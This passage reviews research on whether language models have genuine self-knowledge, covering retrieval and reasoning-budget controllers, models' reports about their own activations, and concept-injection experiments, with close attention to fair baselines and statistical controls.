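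The quality of a system's answers is also weak evidence of its self-knowledge. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) tested 35 retrieval methods on the same datasets and separately checked whether each method's signal predicted which questions the model could answer unaided. One method, DRAGIN, gave some of the best answers, but its signal was almost useless for predicting which questions those were. DRAGIN retrieved documents two or three times per question on average and rewrote its search queries as it went, which could improve answers even if its signal didn't detect when the model needed help.

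Results are similar for newer models. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) compared three policies across 18 combinations of models and datasets, using F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the given and correct answers. Average F1 was 0.409 for never retrieving, 0.472 for always retrieving and 0.488 for retrieving when the model's stated confidence was low. The confidence-based policy was significantly better than always retrieving in only two of the 18 combinations, and significantly worse in one. It beat both other policies in the three combinations where always retrieving did more harm than good, such as Claude on TriviaQA. If retrieval almost never does harm, choosing when to use it can improve accuracy only slightly, however well the model's confidence reflects its knowledge.

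Confidence can still be useful for reducing retrieval. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a small Qwen model retrieved documents for the 25% of questions on which it was least confident, and its accuracy rose by 9.09%, compared with 17.77% when it always retrieved. The paper doesn't include a random policy, but retrieving for a random quarter of the questions should give a quarter of the full gain, or about 4.4%, which is half the gain from using confidence. To show that the advantage came from information about the model, the comparison would also need a popularity rule with its threshold set to retrieve for 25% of questions.

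### Deciding how long to reason

Reasoning models can use more or less computation on a problem, and the constant rule here is to use the same amount on every problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) used this rule as its baseline. Its method samples several answers to every problem, then allocates the rest of a fixed budget by how much those answers disagree. This improved accuracy by up to 2.3% on average over an equal split, mostly when the budget was only four to eight samples per problem.

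A good policy gives the most attempts to problems of middling difficulty and gives up on hopeless ones. The natural heuristic of giving the hardest problems the most attempts can waste attempts. Suppose a checker can recognise a right answer, and the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt. A second attempt then raises the chance of success by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time.

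*Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that the choice between four allocation policies mattered less than the information available to them about the problems. That information didn't have to come from the model itself. On one set of competition problems, with a budget of 16 attempts per problem, the small model Pythia-1.4B solved 14% when the attempts were shared equally and 27% when the policy used a related model's record on the same problems. A related model's record is therefore a demanding baseline for any claim that a model allocates effort by knowing its own limits.

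Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, describe their system as a metacognitive controller. A separate model with four billion parameters reads the reasoning as it unfolds. At the end of each paragraph it chooses whether to let the reasoner continue, ask it to be brief, tell it to skip ahead or tell it to finish. Wen and colleagues compared this with a good range of simpler methods. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B on three mathematics benchmarks and one in science:

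| Method | How it limits reasoning | Accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | It doesn't | 67.0% | 0% |
| NoThinking | Skips the reasoning every time | 52.0% | −56.9% |
| TALE | Sets a token budget before the model starts | 65.0% | −26.0% |
| Dynasor | Stops when successive trial answers agree | 67.5% | −23.8% |
| DEER | Stops when confidence in a trial answer passes a threshold | 68.0% | −32.4% |
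| ASAG | Combines confidence with signals from inside the model | 69.9% | −31.2% |
| ACTS | Uses a trained controller with a fixed token budget | 63.1% | −44.1% |
| MetaCtrl | Uses a trained controller with no budget | 70.5% | −50.0% |

MetaCtrl's accuracy is only slightly higher than ASAG's, but it shortens the reasoning much more. The simpler methods might have done better with tuning. Wen and colleagues took most of these methods' scores from two earlier papers, and they gave ACTS round-number budgets, such as 2,000 tokens for one benchmark and 5,000 for another. A tuned baseline would use the budget or confidence threshold that, on a separate set of problems, gives the best accuracy at MetaCtrl's average length.

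Wen and colleagues also tried consulting the controller on a fixed schedule. With a smaller reasoner, consulting it every 300 tokens lengthened the reasoning on all five benchmarks, and consulting it at transition words cut accuracy sharply on most of them. These tests varied when the controller was consulted, but the controller still decided what to do.

MetaCtrl still needs to be compared with a controller that chooses the same four actions at random, in the same proportions. Reasoning models often keep going after they have found the answer, so an occasional reminder to be brief could help whenever it comes. The proportions may matter. Among the large commercial and open models that Wen and colleagues tried as controllers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most accurate and also chose the actions in the proportions closest to MetaCtrl's. It was still less accurate than MetaCtrl on all five benchmarks,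 so timing may matter too.

A second useful baseline would decide how often to intervene from the question alone. On one mathematics benchmark, MetaCtrl let the reasoner continue 66% of the time on the easiest problems and 77% on the hardest, a pattern that a rule based on difficulty could imitate. But difficulty doesn't explain all of MetaCtrl's behaviour, because MetaCtrl intervened more on science questions than on harder competition mathematics.

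These comparisons would measure how useful the controller is, not the reasoner's knowledge of itself. The controller is an outside observer that reads only the problem and the visible reasoning, and it also works on reasoners absent from its training. If a reasoner decided for itself when to stop, MetaCtrl would be a baseline for any claim of privileged access.

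## Controls for reports about a model's own activations

An outside controller such as MetaCtrl can work well because the reasoner writes out everything the controller needs. Some researchers have therefore asked models to report their own activations, which never appear in the models' text. The researchers record the activations, so they can check whether each report is right. But a model computes its activations from its input, so it may still be possible to infer the correct report from the input.

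### Predicting labels computed from hidden states

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, devised a prominent test of this kind. (They are a different group from the one behind *AwarenessBench*.) They used short first-person sentences from ETHICS, a dataset about everyday morality. One sentence might describe comforting a crying baby, and another telling the baby "I hated her". The test has four steps:

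1. Run each sentence through the model and average its hidden states at one layer over all the tokens.
2. Choose a direction in the space of hidden states and measure how far along it the average lies.
3. Label the sentence 1 if this value is above the median and 0 if it is below.
4. Put labelled sentences in a prompt, describe the labels as scores for the "activation of your brain", and ask the model to label a new sentence.

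The prompt includes neither the activations nor the direction the researchers chose, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples. One direction came from a probe trained to separate moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them, starting with the most.

Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples. It learned the labels from the morality direction fastest and did better on early components than on late ones. It did much worse on all of them than a linear classifier with access to the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, and call this part a "metacognitive space". They don't claim that the test reveals abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

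Someone might predict the morality direction's labels from the sentences alone. Suppose the probe's labels match ordinary moral judgement on 90% of the sentences. A reader who knows nothing about the model could notice that most sentences labelled 1 describe decent behaviour, label new sentences by that rule, and score 90%, more than a model that scored 85%. The principal components have no such obvious meaning, but a direction along which sentences differ a lot may well reflect something visible in the text, such as topic or length.

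No choice of direction removes this problem entirely, because anyone with a copy of the model could compute the labels from the text. But researchers can test whether a predictor that uses much less compute, and does none of the model's processing, predicts the labels just as well. Singh and colleagues reran the experiment with two controls designed to test this.

### Random relabelling

For the morality direction, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral and immoral labels among the sentences before training the probe, so it learned an arbitrary direction that did not correspond to morality. The labels computed from this direction still came from the model's hidden states, so a model with full access to those states could in principle have predicted them perfectly.

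Llama-3.1-8B scored well above chance with the original labels, but its score fell almost to the majority-class rate (the score for always giving the more common label) when the labels were shuffled. Llama-3.1-70B did much the same. This suggests that the models were not reading their hidden states directly, since doing so should not depend on the labels having a meaning that a reader could recognise.

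The drop could also mean that arbitrary labels are harder to learn. The prompts contained at most 499 examples, too few to determine an arbitrary direction when each hidden state has thousands of entries. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with enough examples on a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that accepts very long prompts, and the model's accuracy on the shuffled labels was still low.

That deals with the shortage of examples, but the two tasks still differ in other ways. Li and colleagues found that models do worse on directions that account for little variation, and a probe trained on shuffled labels may not find a direction that accounts for much. Language models may also be bad at learning meaningless rules from a prompt, even when they have all the information they need. A researcher could check this by labelling the sentences with an equally arbitrary rule computed from the words alone.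 If the model failed at that too, its failure on the shuffled labels would be weak evidence about its access to its hidden states.

### Probes on the input embeddings

For the principal components, Singh and colleagues tested how well the labels could be predicted without any of the model's processing. A language model first replaces each token with a fixed vector, called an input embedding, that doesn't depend on the surrounding words. The researchers averaged these embeddings over each sentence and trained a linear probe on the averages to predict the labels computed from the later layers.

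The probes received between 100 and 400 labelled sentences, and the model received the same number in its prompt. The probes matched or beat the model. For Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could predict the labels from the first principal component almost perfectly.

This is the same idea as a question-only baseline for correctness, but with a much cruder predictor. Averaging discards word order, so the probe can't distinguish "I kicked the ball and hugged my brother" from "I hugged the ball and kicked my brother". If such a crude predictor can match the model, a high score on the test is no evidence of privileged access.

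The probe shows that the test can't distinguish privileged access from the shortcut the probe used, but it doesn't show which one the model relied on. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a better version of the test might still require privileged access.

A more informative analysis would check whether the model's predictions add anything to the probe's, since the two could have similar accuracy but be right about different sentences. If combining them raised the score, the model would have some information that the probe lacked, though this might only be word order. Ruling that out would require a second language model that was given the same labelled examples and predicted the same labels.

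For the same reason, if an input-embedding probe failed, that would show only that the labels depend on more than a linear probe can extract from unordered words, not that the model has privileged access.

### Conflicting beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used the same format to test for awareness of a more complicated state. They told a model something false and then asked about it, as in "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York. What is the capital of France?" They wanted to know how strongly the model's hidden states encoded Paris and New York while it reasoned towards an answer.

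To measure this, they copied a hidden state into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Paris, they counted that hidden state as encoding Paris. The "belief dominance" of Paris is the share of hidden states that pass this test, across a range of layers and positions in the text. A "belief" here is a concept that the hidden states encode, whether or not the model treats it as true.

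The researchers sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high classes. They put 30 labelled questions in a prompt, ten from each class, and asked the model to label others. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.42 and 0.54.

Singh and colleagues trained probes to predict the same labels from the input embeddings of just two names. One probe received the subject of the question and the false answer (France and New York), and the other received the true and false answers (Paris and New York). Neither received the rest of the prompt or any indication that it contained a false claim.

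| Accuracy at predicting dominance | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe on true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The probes did at least as well as the models in every column. The probes may have learned something as simple as how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably. The classes in this test were unequal in size, which can inflate the score of a predictor that favours the most common label. With equal classes, Llama's score for the false answer fell from 0.54 to 0.39, while the two probes scored 0.51 and 0.54.

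The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from 450 marked questions, while the models had only the 30 in the prompt. The result therefore shows that the names contain enough information to reach these scores, but not that 30 examples are enough to extract it. A lead as small as 0.50 against 0.46 might disappear if the probes also had only 30.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran several controls of their own. In one, the prompt examples and the test questions presented the false claim in different ways, so the model couldn't learn, for example, to match Britannica with one label and an anonymous Reddit post with another. Accuracy barely changed (0.45 against 0.47). This rules out one cue in the text but not the names, which alone were enough for the probes.

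In another experiment, the researchers altered the hidden states and left the text alone. When they added a hidden state that encoded the false answer, Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high on 47% of questions, up from 17%. Injections of this kind moved the two models' labels on the three-point scale by an average of 0.52 in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 for injections of an unrelated name.

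The labels therefore depend on what the hidden states contain, as does everything else a language model writes. Singh and colleagues point out that a model estimating the label from the two names would also change its estimate if its internal representation of one name were strengthened. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing could produce the result, and note that they chose the injected states with the same measure that defines the labels.

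The study's best evidence comes from a comparison between two models. Llama and Gemma each predicted labels computed from their own hidden states and labels computed from the other's. In the 356 of 1,000 cases where the two labels differed, both models predicted their own labels better. The input-embedding probes don't explain this advantage, because both models read the same text.

However, in all 356 cases Gemma's scores were extreme and Llama's were near zero. In such a lopsided sample, a model that favors certain labels can appear to have self-knowledge. If Llama tends to answer "low" and its own scores in these cases are mostly low, it will predict its own scores better than Gemma's without monitoring anything. Comparing each model's accuracy with that of the best constant answer on the same cases would test this.

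### Random decision weights

Researchers can choose the answer at random instead of checking afterwards whether the input gives it away. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Each agent weighed five attributes, using weights that the models never saw. The researchers drew these weights at random from between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

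The researchers used 50 new choices per agent to estimate the weights each model had learned. The estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had tried to instil. They then asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Each question came in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its choices and infer the weights from them.

| Correlation between reported weights and the weights the fine-tuned model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
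|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The top row shows the control, the original model, which reads the same question and has the same general knowledge but hasn't learned the weights. Its reports show that common sense alone is almost no help in guessing them. The fine-tuned models must therefore base their reports on something they acquired in training. Singh and colleagues say that no other study of self-reports they discuss controls for guessing so carefully.

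It is less clear what the models base their reports on. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes without inspecting the process that makes the choice. The weights are also lasting dispositions, whereas the activations in the other tests are specific to a particular piece of text.

A peer-model baseline would help here and could use existing data. GPT-4o-mini learned from the same 5,000 choices as GPT-4o, so its reports might match GPT-4o's attribute weights about as well as GPT-4o's own reports do. Evidence of privileged access would have to come from attributes that the two models weight differently.

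The training on accurate reports also carried over to 100 new agents for whom the researchers had instilled no preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This matters for anyone hoping to train models to explain themselves, but these preferences were not set by random weights, so another model might guess them equally well. It might use common sense to infer, for example, what Jean Valjean would look for in a breakfast cereal.

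### Predicting later output

Naphade and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by choosing open-ended tasks on which models give different answers. Their test suite, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items of four kinds. A model has to:

- predict a particular word of its own answer, such as the third
- predict how it would divide its probability between two options in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
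- identify which of several similar prompts led it to write a given response
- write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself must then guess.

The design requires varied answers, but the answers may not vary enough. On the dilemmas, the two most similar responses among 11 models had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. On the clue task, every model scored above 90%, which leaves little room for self-knowledge to make a difference.

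Across the suite, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The *p*-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The other models had no record of the target's past behaviour to learn from, unlike the peers that Binder and colleagues trained. The prompts forbade written reasoning, but the models could still have simulated themselves without it.

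For the dilemmas, the baseline is the same model's immediate judgement on the same question. Naphade and colleagues asked the model for this judgement and for a prediction of what it would decide after reasoning, then measured how far each was from the decision it actually reached. If the model has some idea of where its reasoning will lead, the prediction should be closer than the immediate judgement. For GPT-5.2, it was much closer on average.

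The measure of distance may account for some of this. It was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two options is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where *p* is the probability the model gives the first option after reasoning and *q* is the probability in its prediction or immediate judgement. The divergence penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose reasoning leads to a 60–40 split. An immediate judgement of 95–5 has a divergence of 0.56, while a prediction of 50–50 has one of 0.02. If asking for a prediction simply makes the model more cautious, its score can improve a great deal without any foresight. The missing baseline is a constant answer of 50–50, or whichever constant does best on a separate set of dilemmas.

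Introspect-Bench tests predictions about output. Naphade and colleagues left reports about activations to later work, partly because they think even large models have very little ability of this kind.

### Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues asked models to change their activations instead of reporting them. They showed a model labelled sentences and told it to imitate one of the labels, and its hidden states moved in the intended direction. Aoki and colleagues object that a model can do this by writing an obviously kind sentence, since kind sentences produce the hidden states that the morality probe detects.

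Li and colleagues had also run a version in which they replaced the model's sentence with one drawn at random from the dataset. The effect was much smaller but didn't disappear. Aoki and colleagues reply that the model may still have been preparing a kind sentence of its own, and that its hidden states would reflect that plan even while it processed the replacement.

In one study, a model repeats one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it receives a score from 0 to 100 and tries to raise it. The score comes from a probe on the model's hidden states, trained to detect positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, but the model isn't told this. The model can't raise its score by writing something different, and an observer who reads the conversation can't tell what the score measures.

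The researchers ran every sentence under three conditions. The score rewarded a high reading on the probe, such as positive sentiment, in the first condition, rewarded a low reading in the second, and was a random number in the third. On the sentiment dataset, the probe's reading became more positive over the 50 turns in all three conditions, even when the score rewarded negative sentiment, so without the controls, the rise under positive feedback would have looked like success.

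Aoki and colleagues therefore compared the two opposite rewards at the final turn. They tested four models on three datasets at five layers, measuring the effect separately on the probe's reading and on the model's own classification of the sentence (for example, as positive or negative). The difference was statistically significant and in the right direction in 45 of the 120 settings. More than half of the 45 came from the sentiment dataset. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of its 30 settings, but the larger Qwen3-32B succeeded in only six. Every effect was small, and those on the probe's reading were all less than half a standard deviation.

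Even these small effects may not reflect control, because the opposite rewards also put different scores in the conversation. If the probe classifies a sentence as mildly positive, the model sees a run of high scores in one condition and a run of low scores in the other. A long run of high scores might itself make the hidden states more positive, as praise would. Researchers could test this by replaying the scores from a session with a different sentence, so that the model sees realistic scores unrelated to its current activations.

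The weak results don't show that models lack this kind of control. The probes were right only 73% of the time on average, so the feedback was a noisy measure of the model's state. The task also requires more than access, because the model has to work out an unnamed target from a few dozen scores and then find a way to move towards it. Aoki and colleagues treat success on their test as sufficient evidence of privileged control, but say that failure leaves the question open.

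## Controls for detecting altered activations

If researchers alter a model's activations directly on a random half of the trials and keep the text the same, nobody can infer the right report from the prompt, because the prompt doesn't show which trials they altered.

### Concept injection

Lindsey used this design on nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1. To make a vector for a concept such as bread, he asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the hidden states at one layer, from just before this question until the end of the reply.

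A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The ordering requirement excludes cases in which the model infers the injection from its own words. In one such case, Opus 4.1 first denied any injection, then used the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason and remarked that this was odd.

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which suggests a false-alarm rate of at most about 3%.

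If activations are altered in half the trials, a model with a 20% success rate on those trials and no false alarms on the rest would be right 60% of the time, and its yes-or-no answers would have an AUROC of 0.60. A question-only baseline or another model reading the same prompt would score 0.5, however well it understood the question. Singh and colleagues therefore accept that success requires privileged access.

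*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, gives a related reason to take these results seriously. Because the researcher imposes the concept from outside before the model reports it, a correct report can't merely imitate how people describe their thoughts. This reasoning applies only to the parts of the report that a researcher can check. Opus 4.1 also described one injection as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details.

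### Ruling out a tendency to say yes

An injection might disrupt a model so much that it says yes to anything. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The injections didn't make it say yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought just so it could talk about the concept. When Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

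Other models do seem to have a bias towards yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that general shifts in a model's output probabilities could fully explain apparent success in yes-or-no tests. But it also used a test where this bias can't explain success, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to identify which of ten sentences the researchers had perturbed. The model did far better than the 10% expected by chance, though only when the perturbation was injected into an early layer.

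Control questions work best when they closely resemble the real one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment by injecting 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, and Llama 3.1 405B detected between 4.3% and 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama had only 50. Their true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%, respectively, so the lowest detection rates may be no higher than the false-alarm rates.

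Injections rarely led either model to say yes to simple questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. Lederman and Mahowald then kept the original set-up, including the statement about half the trials, but changed what the model was supposed to detect. With one setting, Qwen said it could feel hands on 29% of trials. It agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16.3% of coherent trials.

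Lederman and Mahowald also showed the models a transcript of the experiment and asked whether the model in the transcript had received an injection. At many layers, the models said yes about as often as when asked about themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald therefore doubt the results from those layers. At the layers where the models reported injections into themselves more often than into others, they also said yes to the questions about hands and cows less often than they detected injections. The relevant false-alarm rate is how often models say yes to these closely matched questions during an injection, which can be far above zero.

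### Detecting an injection without naming it

A model injected with "bread" tends to talk about bread whether or not it has detected the injection, so naming the concept is weaker evidence of monitoring than detecting the injection. Lederman and Mahowald found that models often do one without the other. Qwen named the right concept on at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and Llama on at most 12.9%.

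When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and both models often guessed "dog". The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant words for concrete things. "Apple" may be Qwen's default answer, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when told to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so Llama's "apple" guesses need another explanation.

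Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that if detection were sensitive to the concept, even the wrong guesses would be related to it. The grading undermines this argument, because the grader was instructed to accept anything loosely related to the concept, such as "hamburger" for "food", so only unrelated guesses could count as wrong.

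Another experiment avoids this problem because it counted exact mentions of the concept. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, its detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often for injections at the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. These results suggest that the model often names the right concept because the continuing injection pushes it toward that word.

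Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if Opus both detected the injection and named the injected concept, so the 20% success rate may understate how often Opus detected an injection. Researchers should report detection and naming rates separately.

### A prompt that pushes the concept

A general detector of unusual activity could pass Lindsey's test, because "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a third "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt includes statements such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" but the researchers inject nothing.

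The experiment had two versions. In the two-way version, the model could answer only that the experimenters had injected a thought or that they had done nothing. In the three-way version, it could also answer that they had manipulated the prompt.

| Model | Two-way version | Three-way version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Detected injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but also reported injections on gaslight trials | Near chance, with a strong preference for "injection" |
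| Gemma-3-27B | Same pattern as Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly answered that nothing had happened, and didn't tell the two manipulations apart |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Detected some injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials | Guessed at random on both manipulations |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Almost never reported an injection | Rarely reported either manipulation (at most 7.7% of the time), and didn't tell them apart |

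A revised version of the paper reports the same error in four open models, which often misclassified a gaslight prompt as an injection even when instructed to distinguish the two. The results varied with both the concept and the wording of the task. Singh and colleagues searched over layers and strengths and reported each model's best results, so a badly chosen setting probably doesn't explain the failures.

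The three-way test needs its own baseline because the gaslight statements are visible in the text. An outside reader could identify every gaslight trial and guess between the other two conditions, and would be right two thirds of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2). A model that scores near one third is scoring below what reading alone allows. It may have misunderstood the task or been biased toward one label, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it monitors its activations.

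A model could also get every trial right without specifically detecting injections. It could recognise the gaslight trials from the text, then use a general sensitivity to anything unusual to tell injections from ordinary trials. Singh and colleagues agree that success on their test wouldn't by itself establish introspection.

They couldn't test Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-way test.

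### How well a threshold rule could do

Singh and colleagues' rule, which reports tampering whenever a hidden state's length exceeds a threshold, could be very accurate. As a toy example, suppose the length of a model's hidden state follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and an injection adds a vector of length 60 at right angles to the hidden state. The right angle is realistic because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

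By Pythagoras's theorem, the injection increases a length of 100 to √(100² + 60²), or about 117. A rule that flags lengths above 115 will detect 65% of injections and give a false alarm about once in 740 ordinary trials. The rule does much better than Opus 4.1 did, even though it represents neither a thought nor the fact that someone injected it.

Higher accuracy wouldn't establish that a model has a second-order representation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect injections and reached 95.5% accuracy with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues excluded such models because the training may only have built a detector for this task.

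Vector length alone doesn't explain Lindsey's results. A rule based on length would treat a random vector and a concept vector of the same length alike. Concept vectors worked best at strengths of 2 and 4, but random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 out of 100. Macar and colleagues also ruled out vector length as the explanation for which concepts their model detected. A rule could still use a different cue, such as whether the hidden state points in an unusual direction, and no detection rate can exclude every such rule.

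### How Gemma detects an injection

Macar and colleagues looked for the detection mechanism inside Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts. The model detected about 39% of the injections at layer 37 of 62 and gave no false alarms.

They first tested whether the successful vectors merely pointed in a direction that makes the model say yes. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference, then its exact opposite. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one injection could work, but both worked for 23.3% of the pairs.

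The researchers then broke the model's computation down into features, which are patterns of activity that they could measure and change separately. They found a two-stage process:

1. In the layers just after the injection, features that they call evidence carriers respond to the disturbance. There are hundreds of thousands of these, and each contributes only a little. Some respond to particular topics, such as geology, and others to general features of language, such as interjections.
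2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates normally push the model to answer no, so suppressing them allows it to report an injection.

Macar and colleagues tested whether the gates affect the answer by resetting them to their normal levels during an injection, which reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed levels into a run without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept depended on largely different mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detection and naming.

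The ability to detect injections appears to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. The model first distinguished injections from ordinary trials after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When they repeated this kind of training with the preferences shuffled, the ability didn't appear.

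Post-training also seems to make models less likely to report what they detect. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when their models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than on ordinary trials. The blog post *qwen introspection* describes a small Qwen model that denies detecting an injection when simply asked. A low detection rate may therefore be due more to a model not reporting injections than to it failing to detect them.

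This mechanism is more complicated than a general tendency to say yes or a threshold on length, but it could still be just a set of many detectors that trigger a single response. Many of the gates are also active around ordinary negative answers, so they may represent "answer no" rather than "my state is normal". Macar and colleagues describe the process as anomaly detection and say that simulated introspection is hard to distinguish from genuine introspection.

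A useful next step would be to give Gemma the gaslight prompts and measure the same features. If the prompts suppress the gates through the same evidence carriers, the model probably has one detector for both manipulations. If they activate different carriers, the model has information it could use to distinguish the manipulations, even if its answers don't reflect it.

### Noticing a change without knowing its source

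Singh and colleagues treat the ability to distinguish an injection from a prompt as a minimum requirement for second-order processing. But a monitor could detect a change without identifying its cause, just as a person can notice that her heart is racing without knowing whether the cause is coffee or fear. Lindsey allows for this, saying that a model may recognise only one property of an injected thought, such as being unusual in its context. A model that reports an injection after a gaslight prompt may likewise have detected a real change and misidentified its source.

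Singh and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that some prompts probably produce hidden states much like those an injection produces, so it may not always be possible to tell the two apart. A model that confuses them may therefore still have a monitor, but its reports of injections can't be taken literally. This matters to a developer who wants to use such reports to detect tampering.

The reply explains how a monitor could fail the three-way test, but it isn't evidence that one exists. A model might report an injection after a gaslight prompt only because the text is strange. Lederman and Mahowald's results make this less likely, at least for their two models. In one experiment, they replaced an earlier "Ok." from the model with the name of a concept, so that the model seemed to have said "Bread." for no reason. Neither model ever reported an injection when there was none. But the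 gaslight prompts are much more insistent, and Singh and colleagues used different models.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is hard to explain by general sensitivity to anything unusual. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, it more often answered that the word was intentional. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread only after the word, didn't have the same effect.

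If the model were responding only to how unusual its state was, an injection should have made it more suspicious. It became less suspicious, so its answer depended on what the earlier state contained. But this doesn't require the model to represent its own intention. The injection may have made the preceding text seem to be about bread, so that the word fitted. Lindsey could test this by asking the model whether "bread" would be a natural reply from someone else who had read the same text. If the injection changed that answer just as much, the model would be judging how well the word fits the text rather than whether it had meant to say it.

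## Tuning the baseline and testing the difference

When researchers alter a model's activations at random, they know in advance that an outsider who reads only the prompt will score 0.5. With ordinary questions, they have to estimate what an outsider could score, and the estimate depends on how well they build the baseline. A weak baseline or the wrong statistical test can make a model appear to have self-knowledge.

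### Rules for a fair comparison

The baseline should have all the information the model has, except for the information the claim is about. If the claim is that confidence depends on more than the question, the baseline needs the complete question, including any answer options and topic labels in the prompt. In a test of privileged access where the model rates its confidence after answering, the observer should see the answer too.

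A researcher needs three separate sets of questions: one to train the predictors, one to tune their settings, and one for the final comparison. Seo and colleagues divided ParaRel this way, with 5,575 prompts for training, 5,584 for tuning and 13,974 for testing. They used the tuning set to choose which layer of the model the probe should read.

Ideally, the training, tuning and test sets should also come from different domains. In the stricter version of Mintaka, Seo and colleagues trained and tuned on questions about books, movies, music and sports, and tested on geography, politics, history and video games. Tuning could therefore still favour settings that exploit the training domains. Training on books and movies and tuning on music and sports would avoid this.

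Researchers should state how much computation each predictor uses, both in training and for each question. Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition of privileged access depends on this. Computation also matters to companies, which have no reason to pay for 20 verdicts from a large model if a small embedding model predicts errors just as well.

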